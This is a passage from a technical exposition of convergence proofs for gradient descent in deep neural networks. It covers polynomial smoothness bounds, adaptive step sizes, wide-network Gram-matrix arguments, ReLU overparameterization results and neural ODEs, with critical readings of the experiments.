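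Earlier work relaxed the smoothness condition by letting the curvature grow with the gradient. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, saw this pattern in a language model and proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which requires the norm of the matrix of second derivatives to be at most L₀ + L₁‖∇ℒ‖ (L₀ and L₁ are unrelated to depth). Under that condition, gradient descent with clipping, which caps the length of each step, can be arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to convex losses with noisy gradients.

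Even the two-weight network violates this condition. When the target is changed to 1, the gradient is zero wherever w₁ = t and w₂ = 1/t, but the curvature there is t² + 1/t², which has no upper limit. Mu and Klabjan avoid the problem by using the network's structure to bound the smoothness in terms of the weights instead of the gradient.

### A smoothness bound that grows with the weights

The activation must have linear growth, be Lipschitz and have a Lipschitz derivative. Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU and the identity all qualify, but ReLU does not. The loss on each example must be nonnegative, and its derivative with respect to the network's output must be Lipschitz with some constant c. Squared error has c = 2, and c = 1 is large enough for two-class cross-entropy. There are no conditions on the width, depth, starting weights or data.

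Let ‖W‖ be the length of the vector of all the weights. Mu and Klabjan prove that for any two settings W and V,

‖∇f(V) − ∇f(W)‖ ≤ A · P(‖W‖, ‖V‖) · ‖V − W‖,

where P(u, v) is the sum of all products u^j·v^k with j + k ≤ 2L − 2. For tanh, sigmoid and softplus the constant A is 4mL³ times the square of the largest input entry (or of 1, if that is larger), with m the largest layer size, counting the input. GELU adds a factor of about 1.13^(3L), because its slope can slightly exceed 1.

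The degree 2L − 2 comes from the same layer recursion that gave q^(2L−2) on a bounded weight set. A bounded σ would keep the layer outputs from growing, but it would not lower this degree, because the worst case comes from a change in the first layer, whose input is the data. For a tanh chain, the second derivative with respect to the first weight contains the squares of all the later weights, whose product already has degree 2L − 2. Assuming linear growth instead of boundedness therefore does not raise the degree, though a bounded σ could still improve the lower-order terms.

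The gradient of the loss is the average over examples of the loss's slope times ∇f, and either factor can change. A change in the slope is at most c times the change in the output, which has degree L − 1, and it multiplies a gradient of degree L − 1. A change in ∇f has degree 2L − 2, and it multiplies the slope itself. That slope is at most the square root of 2c times the example's loss, because a steeper function whose slope changes at rate c would have to dip below zero. Together the two parts give

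‖∇ℒ(V) − ∇ℒ(W)‖ ≤ 2cA · (1 + √ℒ(W)) · P(‖W‖, ‖V‖) · ‖V − W‖.

Mu and Klabjan call this double polynomial smoothness because it involves the weights at both endpoints. It involves the loss at only one endpoint. This helps later because, once the loss is known to fall, its starting value bounds the loss factor for the whole run.

### A step size that follows the weights

To choose a safe step from W, one needs a bound that does not refer to the weights after the step, since those depend on the step size. Mu and Klabjan integrate the gradient along the straight line from W to V. No point on the line is longer than ‖W‖ + d, where d = ‖V − W‖, so the powers of ‖V‖ expand into powers of ‖W‖ and d. With S(W) = 1 + ‖W‖ + … + ‖W‖^(2L−2), the result is

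ℒ(V) ≤ ℒ(W) + ∇ℒ(W)·(V − W) + M(1 + √ℒ(W)) · S(W) · (d²/2 + d³/3 + … + d^(2L)/(2L)).

The textbook version has only the d² term, and β replaces the factors before the bracket. For activations whose constants do not exceed 1, the constant M is 2^(2L)·A·L·c.

The step-size rule is

η_k = 1 / (2LM · (1 + √ℒ(W(k))) · S(W(k))).

Under this rule each step has length at most 1, so the higher powers of d are no larger than d². The bracket has 2L − 1 terms, and each now contributes at most η_k‖∇ℒ‖²/(2L). The linear term contributes −η_k‖∇ℒ‖², so every step lowers the loss by at least η_k‖∇ℒ‖²/(2L). Adding up the steps, with ℒ₀ the starting loss, gives

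η₀‖∇ℒ(W(0))‖² + … + η_{K−1}‖∇ℒ(W(K−1))‖² ≤ 2Lℒ₀.

The rule uses only the current loss and the current length of the weights, but the steps are tiny. For a four-layer tanh network with 512 units per layer, 512 inputs between −1 and 1, and c = 1, the factor 2LM is 2³⁰, about a billion. Random starting weights of variance 1/512 have a total length of about 39, and S(W) is about 4 billion. At a loss of 1, the guaranteed step size is about 10⁻¹⁹, whereas Mu and Klabjan's experiments use fixed step sizes of 0.05 to 0.1.

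### How fast the weights can grow

The last inequality implies that the smallest squared gradient norm over K steps is at most 2Lℒ₀ divided by the training time, which is the sum of the step sizes. If the length of the weight vector never exceeds some R, a constant step size is safe, so the training time grows in proportion to K and the bound shrinks at the usual rate of 1/K. If the weights grow, the step sizes shrink, and the proof has to show that their sum still grows without limit.

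The difficulty is circular, because the step sizes depend on how far the weights have grown and the growth depends on the steps. Mu and Klabjan break the circle by induction on ‖W‖^N with N = 2L − 2, the term that dominates S(W). One step raises ‖W‖^N by roughly N‖W‖^(N−1)·η‖∇ℒ‖. The rule keeps η‖W‖^N below 1, so the increase is at most Nη^(1/N)‖∇ℒ‖. Summing over the steps, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and using the bound 2Lℒ₀ leads to

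‖W(K)‖^N ≤ c₁ · √(sum over k < K of (1 + ‖W(k)‖^N)^((N−2)/N)) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the network and the start but not on K. The weights at step K are now under the control of the weights at earlier steps.

Suppose that ‖W(k)‖^N ≤ αk^(N/(N+2)) + c₂ held at every earlier step. Each term in the sum then grows at most like k^((N−2)/(N+2)), the sum like K^(2N/(N+2)), and its square root like K^(N/(N+2)), which matches the assumed growth rate. The new coefficient grows more slowly than √α, so a large enough α makes it smaller than α and completes the induction step. Since N/(N+2) = (L−1)/L, the step sizes shrink no faster than K^(−(L−1)/L) and their sum grows at least like K^(1/L).

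A shorter argument gives the same exponent and shows where it comes from. Suppose every gradient so far has been longer than some ε. The step lengths η‖∇ℒ‖ then add up to at most 1/ε times the sum of η‖∇ℒ‖², so the weights have moved a distance of at most 2Lℒ₀/ε. On a region of that size S(W) is at most of order ε^(−(2L−2)), and no step size was smaller than a constant times ε^(2L−2). Each step uses up at least η·ε² of the budget 2Lℒ₀, so the number of steps is at most of order ε^(−2L). Solving for ε² gives Mu and Klabjan's theorem:

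smallest ‖∇ℒ(W(k))‖² over K steps = O(K^(−1/L)).

The hidden constant grows exponentially with L and polynomially with the width, the starting loss and the starting weights. Depth also slows the rate. Halving the bound takes 2^L times as many steps, or 4 times as many for two layers and 256 for eight. With eight layers, reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred million times as many steps. If the weights stay below R, the exponent no longer depends on depth, but the constant still includes a factor of R^(2L−2).

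Mu and Klabjan prove no lower bound, so the slowdown could be an artefact of the proof. For the rate to be as slow as K^(−1/L), the weights would have to grow almost as fast as the proof allows, and the curvature along their path would have to stay near its worst value for weights of that size. There is reason to doubt that both usually happen, because the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss tends to zero as a classifier grows confident and its weights keep growing, while the bound still uses the constant c.

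### What the CIFAR-10 experiments test

Mu and Klabjan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with GELU units, width 512 and batches of 512 images. Their adaptive step size keeps the shape of the rule but drops its constants:

η_k = 0.75 · ‖W(0)‖^(2L−2) / ((1 + √ℒ(W(k))) · S(W(k))).

With four layers, this step size reduced the loss faster and more steadily than constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. This supports shrinking the steps as the weights grow, but it is only weak evidence for the exact formula. The adaptive step size starts at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 when the loss is near that of random guessing, which is several times the largest constant step size, so some of its advantage may come from a large early step followed by decay.

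Depth is harder to isolate because deeper networks usually have more weights. Mu and Klabjan built networks in which every layer after the first reuses a fixed block of the first layer's weights, so the number of weights is the same at any depth. The theorem covers these networks because the proof requires only that the norm of a layer's weights not exceed that of the full weight vector. Over 100 passes through the data, deeper networks converged more slowly with both kinds of step size. The eight-layer network was the slowest, even though its adaptive step size was higher for much of training.

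Mu and Klabjan conclude from their experiments that the dependence on depth is fundamental, at least for the broad class that includes shared weights, but their analysis leaves open whether it is a real limitation or an artefact. It is safer to treat the question as open, because the experiments compare loss curves and do not estimate the exponent 1/L. The theorem's slowdown comes from steep regions that force small steps, but training can also be slow because the loss is flat. In the experiments, deeper networks spent longer on an initial plateau, which Mu and Klabjan attribute to a flatter region around the start. The gradient on a plateau is already small, which counts as progress under the theorem.

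The two-layer network with shared weights was the exception, as its loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off above the loss of every deeper network. Mu and Klabjan continued training for 1,000 passes, and the weights kept growing although the loss had stopped changing much. They interpreted this as convergence to a stationary point at infinity, where the gradient tends to zero only as the weights grow without limit. The one-weight loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) behaves this way, since its slope tends to zero only as w goes to infinity. The theorem allows for such runs, but a proof that assumes bounded weights would exclude them.

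The theorem guarantees a small gradient but not a low loss, so a run that settles at the saddle point a = w = 0 of the loss for the network with output aw also satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the smallest gradient during the run, so a later gradient may be larger.

### Transformers and other architectures

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, used polynomial smoothness shortly before Mu and Klabjan did, and for a much wider range of networks. Wang proves that if two functions, and their gradients, have bounds and Lipschitz constants that grow at most polynomially with their inputs, then so do their sum, product and composition. It is therefore enough to check each building block of a network. Attention, convolution and the usual normalization layers satisfy the condition, as do tanh, GELU and even z². A pre-normalized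 transformer, the design behind many language models, is a composition of such blocks. Because the result is so general, it leaves the degree of the polynomial unspecified, so Wang obtains no counterpart of the rate K^(−1/L).

Wang works out the polynomial in more detail for residual networks that normalize the input of every layer. The normalization divides a vector u by √(‖u‖² + s²), where s is a small positive constant. The normalized vector never exceeds length 1, which limits each layer's output as a bounded activation would, and the outputs add up over the layers instead of multiplying. The constant also keeps the slope at most 1/s, which avoids the unlimited steepness that Soleymani and colleagues exploited.

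To compare two weight settings, Wang applies a discrete Grönwall inequality in which layers take the place of training steps. If eᵢ is the difference between the two networks after layer i, then

eᵢ ≤ (1 + λᵢ)·eᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ‖V − W‖,

where λᵢ and bᵢ are polynomials in the weights. A difference that arises in one layer grows by the product of the factors 1 + λᵢ over all later layers. Scaling each correction by 1/L would remove this growth, but Wang's networks need not have that scaling.

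Unlike Mu and Klabjan, Wang uses a constant step size and proves that the weights stay in a ball until the gradient is small. The argument uses a dissipative condition, which limits how strongly gradient descent can push the weights away from some stationary point W*. Within a distance R of W*, wherever the gradient is longer than a chosen threshold ε, it requires

∇ℒ(W)·(W − W*) ≥ −κ‖∇ℒ(W)‖².

A step of gradient descent can then increase the squared distance to W* by at most η(2κ + η)‖∇ℒ‖². The sum of η‖∇ℒ‖² is again at most a multiple of the starting loss. With a step size of at most 1/β, where β is the smoothness constant for the ball, and no larger than 1, the weights never leave the ball of radius

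R = √(‖W(0) − W*‖² + (4κ + 2)ℒ₀), for κ ≥ 0.

Wang shows that every continuously differentiable loss satisfies the condition with κ = R/ε. Substituting this value into the formula for R gives a radius of about 4ℒ₀/ε for small ε, the same 1/ε growth as in the short argument above. In the worst case, then, a smaller final gradient requires a larger ball, a larger β and a smaller step. If the loss is convex near W*, κ can be 0 and the ball need not grow.

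The assumption about width is hard to meet in practice. In Wang's main examples, one layer near the output has more than Nd units, where N is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input and output. The other layers may be narrow. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the wide layer would need more than 150 million units. Mu and Klabjan object that such a width never occurs in practice, and their own theorem has no width condition.

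In exchange, the wide layer gives Wang an inequality of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type at every step:

‖∇ℒ(W(k))‖² ≥ (2μ_k/N)·ℒ(W(k)), with μ_k > 0.

The result holds for almost every starting point and, with probability 1, for data drawn from a continuous distribution. The layers may need arbitrarily small adjustments to their scale, and finitely many step sizes are excluded. The proof relies on the activations being analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near each point. A determinant built from analytic functions is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, so if it is nonzero for one choice of weights and inputs, it is nonzero for almost all choices.

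If the numbers μ_k stayed above some positive constant, the loss would fall exponentially to zero. But they may shrink towards zero during training, and the loss may then fall more slowly or stop above its minimum. Wang's theorem therefore guarantees only that the gradient falls to the threshold ε. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of volume zero fits all the training examples exactly. However, the weights can approach a point in that set without entering it.

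## Wide deep networks whose weights stay near their starting values

In Wang's proof, the numbers μ_k may shrink towards zero. Earlier proofs avoid this by making every layer very wide. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the weights of such a network stay close to their random starting values. The counterpart of μ_k then stays above a fixed positive value, and gradient descent reaches zero training loss.

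Their paper introduced this argument for deep networks by extending two ideas from papers of the same year on networks with one hidden layer. Li and Liang showed that the weights of a very wide network stay close to their starting values, and Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh tracked the network's predictions instead of its weights.

Width limits movement because many units share the work. Take one hidden layer with output

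f(x) = (a₁σ(w₁x) + … + a_mσ(w_mx))/√m,

where each aᵣ is 1 or −1 and each wᵣ starts as a random number of size about 1. If every wᵣ moves by 1/√m in the direction that raises f, each unit adds about 1/m to the output, and the m units together add about 1. With a million units, a weight needs to move by only about 0.001 for the prediction to change by 1.

### Prediction errors and the Gram matrix

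The deep network has L hidden layers of m units and a linear output:

hᵢ = √(κ/m)·σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁), f(x) = a·h_L.

Every entry of the matrices Wᵢ and the vector a starts as an independent standard normal random number. The constant κ depends only on σ and scales the layer outputs to a length of about 1 at the start. The n training inputs have length 1, the targets are bounded, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent trains all the weights.

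Both σ and σ′ must be Lipschitz, but σ may be unbounded, and softplus is the guiding example. σ doesn't need a bound because the weights start at random. If the layers are wide enough, every hᵢ initially has a length between 1/2 and 2 with high probability, and that length cannot change much while the weights stay near their starting values.

Let e(k) be the vector of the n prediction errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ after k steps. The gradient of the loss is the sum of eⱼ∇f(xⱼ) over the examples, so a small step changes the prediction for xᵢ by about −η times the sum over j of Gᵢⱼeⱼ, where

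Gᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

Hence e(k+1) ≈ (I − ηG(k))e(k). The n × n matrix G is the Gram matrix of the gradients, also known as the neural tangent kernel matrix. Its entry Gᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects the prediction for xⱼ also shifts the prediction for xᵢ. A Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step, so the smallest eigenvalue limits how fast the whole error shrinks.

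Suppose two very similar inputs give G₁₁ = G₂₂ = 1 and G₁₂ = 0.99, so the eigenvalues of G are 1.99 and 0.01. With η = 0.5, one step removes 99.5% of the error the two predictions share. The error in the difference between them shrinks by only 0.5% per step, and about 0.7% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The small eigenvalue of G therefore reflects how hard it is to fit different labels to similar inputs.

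The squared norm of the loss gradient equals eᵀGe, which is at least λ‖e‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. Since ‖e‖² is twice the loss, this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = λ. The proof still needs a positive lower bound on λ that holds throughout training.

### Why the weights stay close

As the width tends to infinity, the Gram matrix G at the start of training approaches a fixed matrix that depends on the inputs, the depth and σ, but not on the random initial weights. Du and colleagues use only the last hidden layer's contribution to G. The other layers' contributions have no negative eigenvalues, so leaving them out cannot raise the estimated training speed. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width limit of the last hidden layer's contribution.

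Assume for the moment that the loss has shrunk at every step so far by at least the factor 1 − ηλ₀/2. The error ‖e(k)‖ then shrinks by the square root of that factor, and the lengths of the errors at all the steps add up to at most 4‖e(0)‖/(ηλ₀). In any one layer, a step has a length of at most ηQ√n‖e(k)‖, where Q bounds the gradient of f with respect to that layer. The total distance that a layer's weights travel is therefore at most

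4Q√n·‖e(0)‖/λ₀.

This bound does not depend on the number of steps or the step size. The factor e^(βT) from Grönwall's inequality is absent because the gradients shrink to zero, so the steps form a convergent geometric series and the weights stop moving before small differences can compound. The bound also does not depend on the width, except through the random start. The matrix Wᵢ begins with m² entries of size about 1 and moves by a bounded total distance, so an average entry moves by an amount of order 1/m.

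Depth does appear, inside Q. The backward pass multiplies by a slope and a matrix at every layer, and the proof allows for a factor of g each time, where

g = 2·√κ·C·2.

Here C is the Lipschitz constant of σ. A random m × m matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of about 2√m. The scaling by √(κ/m) cancels the √m, which leaves one of the factors of 2. The other allows for changes in the weights. For softplus, g is about 4, and Q is at most a constant times g^L.

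### How a small movement affects the Gram matrix

The entry of the last hidden layer's Gram matrix for the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

h_{L−1}(xᵢ)·h_{L−1}(xⱼ) × (κ/m)·Σᵣ aᵣ²σ′(zᵣ(xᵢ))σ′(zᵣ(xⱼ)),

where zᵣ is the weighted sum that enters unit r. Suppose that each matrix Wᵢ has moved by at most √m·R since the start. The layer outputs obey the same kind of recursion as on a bounded weight set, with g in the place of q. After L layers the difference is at most a constant times

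(1 + g + … + g^(L−1))·R.

This step needs only a Lipschitz σ. The slopes σ′(zᵣ) change too, and a Lipschitz σ′ keeps their change proportional to the change in zᵣ. Without that condition, small changes in the zᵣ could alter many slopes and therefore the Gram matrix. The output weights aᵣ also move, but their contribution is small and does not grow with depth.

Every entry of the matrix thus changes by at most a constant times g^L·R, and the n × n matrix as a whole by at most n times as much. The bound on the distance travelled gives R as a constant times g^L·n/(λ₀√m), since the starting errors have a total length of order √n. The change in the Gram matrix is therefore at most of order g^(2L)n²/(λ₀√m). It stays below λ₀/4 if

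m ≥ constant × g^(4L)·n⁴/λ₀⁴.

This calculation gives the width n⁴·2^O(L) in the theorem, where O(L) stands for some fixed multiple of L. With g = 4 and ten layers, the depth factor 2^O(L) alone exceeds 10²³.

Induction removes the assumption about the loss. With enough width, the last layer's Gram matrix starts with a smallest eigenvalue of at least 3λ₀/4. If the loss has fallen at the assumed rate up to step k, the weights are still close to their start, the matrix has changed by at most λ₀/4, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2. The next step then also lowers the loss at the assumed rate, provided the step size is small enough to keep the second-order terms in check. A Lipschitz σ′ bounds those terms, and the step size must be of order λ₀/(n²·2^O(L)). The conclusion is that, with high probability over the random start,

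ℒ(W(k)) ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k·ℒ(W(0)).

### Why σ must not be a polynomial

This argument does not show that λ₀ is positive. Du and colleagues prove that separately, and they assume that σ is analytic and not a polynomial only for that proof. The proof also requires that no two inputs are parallel.

A related matrix for one hidden layer makes the reason visible. Its entries are averages of σ(w·xᵢ)σ(w·xⱼ) over random weights w, and for inputs of length 1 they have the form

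b₀ + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + b₃ρ³ + …, with ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ,

where no coefficient is negative. On the diagonal ρ is 1, and for two inputs that are not parallel |ρ| is less than 1, so a high power of ρ is close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. The matrix of these powers is nearly the identity, and its eigenvalues are all positive. Each of the other terms contributes a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so one high power with a positive coefficient is enough. An activation that is not a polynomial always supplies one.

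A polynomial activation can limit which labels a network can fit. If a network has one hidden layer, activation σ(z) = z² and two input numbers x₁ and x₂, its output is always a linear combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Three coefficients cannot fit arbitrary labels on four inputs, so the Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue at any width.

The condition on parallel inputs also matters. A tanh network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) for all weights, so it cannot output 1 for both x and −x.

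### Scaling the corrections of a residual network

Du and colleagues' main theorem concerns the residual rule

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (c/(L√m))·σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The perturbation argument is the same, except that a layer now multiplies an inherited difference by at most 1 + c′/L instead of g, with c′ a fixed multiple of c. The product over all layers, (1 + c′/L)^L, therefore stays below e^(c′) at any depth.

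If each layer amplifies a difference by a factor of 1.5, the difference grows by a factor of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸, over 50 layers. If the correction accounts for 0.5 of that 1.5 and is divided by the depth, each layer amplifies the difference by 1.01, and the growth over 50 layers is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. The same scaling also limits how far chance deviations grow at the random start.

The required width falls to about n⁴L². The theorem requires a width of order n⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁶), and λ₀ is proportional to 1/L² because the scaling puts a factor of 1/L in the last layer's gradient. Substituting this gives n⁴L⁸/L⁶, which is n⁴L². Another term in the width condition becomes n²L⁴ up to a logarithmic factor, and it is the larger term when the network has more layers than there are training examples. Du and colleagues summarise the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε as n²·log(1/ε), but the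 same substitution in their theorem gives n²L²·log(1/ε).

They suggest that residual connections make deep networks easier to train because the width needed in the proofs drops from exponential to polynomial. This compares two upper bounds, so the explanation holds only if plain networks need exponential width. They acknowledge in a footnote that plain networks may not, and that ReLU with careful random initialization may avoid the exponential requirement.

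### A polynomial bound for plain ReLU networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved this independently at the same time in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. Their theorem covers plain networks with ReLU units, whose slope is not Lipschitz, yet the width and the number of steps are still polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs. It also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of the examples. The extensions include convolutional and residual networks.

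Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid exponential growth by bounding the product of the random matrices instead of multiplying the worst cases at each layer. The weights start with variance 2/m, so a matrix roughly doubles the squared length of any fixed vector. ReLU then sets about half of the entries to zero, which halves the squared length, so the layer outputs keep a length of about 1 at any depth. In the worst direction, one matrix followed by ReLU can still double a vector's length, so a layer-by-layer bound for L layers would give 2^L. They prove that a product of these random layers stretches no vector by more than a constant times √L. For 50 layers, 2^L is about 10¹⁵ and √L is about 7.

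ReLU has a kink at zero, so no condition on σ″ limits the effect of a unit's weighted sum changing sign. The proof instead bounds the number of units whose sums can change sign while the weights stay near their starting values.

The exponent 2/3 in that count comes from balancing two groups of units. In a layer of m units, the weighted sums start with a size of about 1/√m. Training then changes the vector of sums by a length of ω. For any threshold s/√m, roughly a share s of the units start with a sum smaller in size than the threshold, and any of these may switch. A unit above the threshold switches only if its sum changes by at least s/√m. The squared changes add up to ω², so at most a share ω²/s² of the units can do this. The two shares are equal when s = ω^(2/3), so at most about m·ω^(2/3) units switch. The bound in the paper is this number times L. For ω = 0.001, about one unit in a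 hundred can switch, before the factor L.

Sign switches alter a layer's outputs, and the altered outputs cause more switches in the next layer. Bounding each effect by the other, layer by layer, would bring back constants that multiply with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead bound both together in a double induction, which they describe as the most technical part of the proof. Every layer's output then changes by at most a constant times ωL^(5/2).

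In place of a Lipschitz gradient they obtain what they call semi-smoothness. For weights W near the start and a small step V,

ℒ(W + V) ≤ ℒ(W) + ∇ℒ(W)·V + A₁‖V‖·√ℒ(W) + A₂‖V‖².

The term with A₁ does not appear in the textbook inequality. It is proportional to the length of the step instead of its square, so it could cancel the progress of a gradient step. The term reflects the units that switch sign, and its effect weakens as the width grows, because the weights of a wider network move less relative to their size and fewer units switch. The loss has kinks at any width, but each unit matters little when there are very many.

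Progress also requires a large gradient wherever the loss is large. For a network with one output, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that ‖∇ℒ‖² is at least of order (δm/n²)·ℒ near the starting weights. This is another inequality of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type, with an explicit constant instead of an eigenvalue. The proof uses the fact that two inputs a distance δ apart have outputs separated by a distance of order δ in every layer.

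The two papers state their bounds in different units, so they are hard to compare. Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not specify the degree of their polynomials and say that they did not try to reduce it. The ReLU exponents in the table come from Du and colleagues' reading of an early version of that paper and omit its logarithmic factors.

| Network | Condition on σ | Width | Width for n = 1,000 and L = 10 |
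|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Du and colleagues) | σ and σ′ Lipschitz | n⁴·2^O(L) | 10¹² × 2^O(10) |
| Residual with factor 1/L (Du and colleagues) | σ and σ′ Lipschitz | n⁴L² | 10¹⁴ |
| Plain (Allen-Zhu and colleagues) | ReLU | n³⁰L³⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

If the depth factor for smooth activations is 4^(4L), as for softplus, then at n = 1,000 the smooth bound is smaller than the polynomial bound for networks of up to fifty-odd layers. No real network comes close to any of these widths.

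The table also leaves out λ₀. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that it depends on n and L in a way nobody had worked out, so a width of n⁴/λ₀⁴ could be far larger than n⁴. For two nearly identical inputs, as in the example with G₁₂ = 0.99, the factor 1/λ₀⁴ is 10⁸.

The ReLU theorem shows that a plain network near its random start does not need a width exponential in the depth L, so the exponential in the proof for smooth activations comes from multiplying worst-case bounds across layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that most of their large exponents come from handling ReLU's kink, and that smooth activations would significantly improve their bounds.

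### Second derivatives of wide networks

Work on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights, shows the same improvement for smooth activations. Liu, Zhu and Belkin proved in 2020 that in a wide network of width m, the Hessian's norm is at most c_H/√m when the weights lie within a distance ρ of their starting values. If the weights move a bounded distance, the gradient of f therefore changes by an amount of order 1/√m, which also explains why the Gram matrix barely changes. However, c_H grows like ρ^(3L).

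*Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (2022) reduces c_H to a polynomial in L. It also enlarges the region by using ρ to limit how far each matrix's change can stretch a vector, rather than the total change in its entries, and by letting ρ grow with the width as long as it stays below √m. An exponential dependence on depth remains through powers of γ, which bounds how much one layer can stretch a vector anywhere in the region, but small enough starting weights keep γ at or below 1.

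Small weights keep the second derivatives from exploding, but they can bring back the vanishing gradient problem. A large random matrix stretches a typical vector only about half as much as the vector it stretches most, so a worst-case factor of 1 means a typical factor of about 1/2.

### Networks of continuous depth

A residual network whose corrections shrink like 1/L has a limit as the number of layers goes to infinity. If all layers share one weight matrix W, the layer outputs merge into a curve h(t) that solves

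dh/dt = (s/√m)·Wσ(h), for t from 0 to τ.

Here t is a position in depth, τ is the total depth-time and s is the scale of the weights. Such a network is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs*, extended the Gram matrix argument to these networks and worked out what it requires of σ.

A Lipschitz σ ensures that the equation has exactly one solution for any finite τ. Without this condition, the solution can become infinite in finite time. For example, if σ(z) = z², with a single unit and all constants equal to 1, the equation is dh/dt = h², and the solution that starts at 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The backward pass is another differential equation, for the sensitivity of the output to h(t). Once h(t) is known, this equation is linear with bounded coefficients, so a Lipschitz σ is sufficient here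 too.

Gao and colleagues use a Lipschitz σ′ to bound the error that arises when a computer replaces the curve with L discrete layers. They prove that the gradient of the discrete network differs from the true gradient by at most a constant times 1/L, whatever the width. Because the bound holds at every width, taking the width to infinity before the depth gives the same result as the reverse order, so the Gram matrix of a neural ODE has a well-defined limit. Without such a bound, the order can change the result, as it does for m/(m + L), which tends to 1 if m goes to infinity first and to 0 if L does.

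Grönwall's inequality again gives exponential bounds, now in depth-time instead of training time. The length of h(t) is at most of order √m·e^(AsCt), where A is an absolute constant, and the bound on the sensitivity grows in the same way from the output back to the input. Together, they give a factor e^(AsCτ) in the gradient bound and in the width that the convergence proof requires. This is the factor e^(c′) for residual networks, with c′ proportional to sτ. Dividing the same depth-time into 1,000 layers instead of 100 does not increase this factor, but doubling τ squares it. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing s proportional to 1/τ.

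A smallest eigenvalue that is positive at every finite depth could still tend to zero as L goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues rule this out by writing the limiting Gram matrix as an integral over depth. Their conclusion is that a Lipschitz σ that is nonlinear and not a polynomial gives a positive λ₀, without the assumption that σ is analytic. For a wide enough network, gradient descent with η at most 1/‖X‖², where X is the matrix of inputs, then satisfies

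ℒ(W(k)) ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/16)^k·ℒ(W(0)) with high probability.

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient width exists. Part of the width requirement is explicit, of order n³·log(n)/λ₀³ times an exponential in sτ, but another part comes from a limit whose rate of convergence the proof does not determine.

As stated, the theorem is slightly too general because it requires only that the inputs differ, which allows both x and −x. With tanh units, a neural ODE of this form satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) for all weights, as does a plain tanh network without biases. If x and −x both have the label 1, the loss therefore never falls below 1. The proof fails at the claim that infinitely many even and infinitely many odd coefficients b_p are positive, since an odd function such as tanh has only odd coefficients. Forbidding opposite inputs fixes this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every input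 the same final coordinate, which acts as a bias.

### What the neural ODE experiments test

The experiments support the approximation results. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Gao and colleagues compared a neural ODE with its discrete versions of 10 to 1,000 layers, using softplus units and the same random weights. Both the output and gradient differences fell like 1/L at every width they tried. The Gram matrix approached its infinite-width limit at a rate between 1/√m and 1/m, closer to 1/√m.

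They also trained networks of width 500 to 4,000 on 1,000 examples for 100 passes through the data. At widths above 1,000, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix stayed positive throughout. At smaller widths they report negative values, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so these are probably rounding errors around zero. The weights stayed within a bounded distance of their starting values, although that distance grew with width, and the wider networks reached a low loss sooner. The behaviour the theorem describes therefore seems to appear at widths far below those the proof requires.

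Softplus networks trained faster than ReLU networks. Gao and colleagues think more accurate gradients are the likely reason, which would fit the role of σ′ in the 1/L error bound. But softplus and ReLU differ in ways other than smoothness, such as their values near zero, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

Networks with quadratic units also had a positive smallest eigenvalue, though they converged more slowly. This is consistent with the theory, because a polynomial activation fails only when there are too many examples for its degree. Images of 784 pixels have 307,720 different products of two pixel values, far more than the 1,000 examples.

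Networks with a long depth-time and no 1/τ scaling made little progress early in training, which Gao and colleagues attribute to accumulated numerical errors. So the exponential growth of h(t) in the bounds is a problem in practice as well as in the proof.

### Weights that move far

While the weights stay near their start, the network is almost a linear model:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W(0)) + ∇f(x; W(0))·(W − W(0)).

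The gradients at the random start serve as fixed features of the input, and training only sets the weight on each one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that existing results show gradient descent succeeding only where kernel methods, which also use fixed features, succeed too. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite their follow-up work on three-layer residual networks that provably learn functions no kernel method can learn as efficiently. The near-start argument cannot cover those networks, and it concerns only the training loss, so a network that meets the theorem's conditions may still predict poorly on new inputs.

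In practice, weights often leave the region that the theorems allow. Allen-Zhu and colleagues examined the loss around the training path of VGG-19 and several residual networks on small colour images. Even outside that region, the gradient stayed large enough, and following it lowered the loss. This is encouraging, but the proof does not explain it, since the Gram matrix may have changed completely by then.

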